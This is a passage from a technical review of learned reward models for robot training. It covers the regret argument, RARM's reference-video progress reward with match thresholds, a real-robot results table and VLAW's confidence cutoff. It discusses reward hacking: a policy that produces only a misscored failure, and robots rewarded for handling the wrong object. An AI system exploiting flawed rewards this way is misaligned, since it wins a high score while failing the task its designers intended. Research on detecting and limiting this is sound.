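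However, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Luo and colleagues, shows theoretically that a low average error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best possible policy would. Suppose a reward model scores every execution correctly except one kind of failure, which it scores 1 instead of 0, and this failure makes up one in a thousand of the test videos. The model's average error is 0.001. A policy that learns to produce only this failure gets a perfect score from the model but no true reward, so its regret is as high as it can be.

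This is consistent with the finding by Lee and colleagues that more accurate versions of a reward model trained better policies (r = 0.83). Lower error can improve policies on average without ensuring that a particular policy is good.

### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

If a reward model's errors come mostly from unfamiliar situations, it could give no reward whenever it isn't confident. *RARM* does this with a single successful video of the task, the reference. It cuts the reference into short overlapping clips and gives each clip $j$ a progress value $\pi_j$ from its position in time. As the robot moves, a comparison network scores its latest five frames against every reference clip and finds the best match, $j^*$. The progress estimate changes only under two conditions:

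$$p_t=\begin{cases}\pi_{j^*} & \text{if the match score is at least } \delta_{j^*} \text{ and } \pi_{j^*}>p_{t-1},\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot earns a reward of 1 when $p_t$ rises and 0 otherwise. Suppose it lifts the red cup, bringing its progress to 0.5, then drops it and continues towards the sink with an empty gripper. The best match may then be the reference clip at 0.8, which shows the cup over the sink. If the match is too weak, the robot gets no reward and its progress stays at 0.5. It isn't penalized for dropping the cup, but it can't earn reward twice for the same progress by picking the cup up again.

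The threshold $\delta_j$ varies between clips because some movements match everything more strongly than others. It equals the best score that clip $j$ receives when the reference is compared with itself, minus 0.5. If the threshold is too strict, progress seldom changes and the reward becomes nearly sparse. In simulation, policies did worse both with a stricter threshold and with none, but only two tasks were tested.

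In a comparison of one failed and one successful attempt at folding cloth, RARM gave the failure half as much reward as the success. With the same rule of one point for each new high, GVL, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine gave the failure 84% to 97% as much as the success. Without its threshold, RARM gave the failure nearly twice as much as the success. This is a single pair of attempts, but it suggests that the threshold matters more than the comparison network.

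On a real two-armed robot, the researchers trained policies for 90 attempts per task and then counted successes in 30 trials.

| Task | Initial policy | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

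Robometer's frequent rewards led to worse results on passing the container than a plain success signal did, so a dense reward with errors can be worse than a sparse one. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because RARM also had a video of the task done correctly. RARM needs such a video for every task and has difficulty with repetitive tasks, where the same image appears at several levels of progress.

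*VLAW* (2026) uses a simpler threshold. Its reward model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, answered "yes" too often when asked whether an attempt had succeeded, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this substantially reduced false positives.

Thresholds like these work when the model is less confident about its mistakes than about its correct answers. In the drawer task, however, Robometer's probability of success passed 0.6 more often for wrong-object failures than for successes. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures still ranked above successes when the threshold was 0.5 or 0.7.

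RARM was not tested on failures in which the robot handles the wrong object. In one experiment, the reference video showed an object with a different colour, shape and texture from the one in front of the robot, and the policy learned about as well as with a matching video. This tolerance allows a video to be reused for different objects, but it may also lead the network to reward the robot for handling the blue cup instead of the red one.
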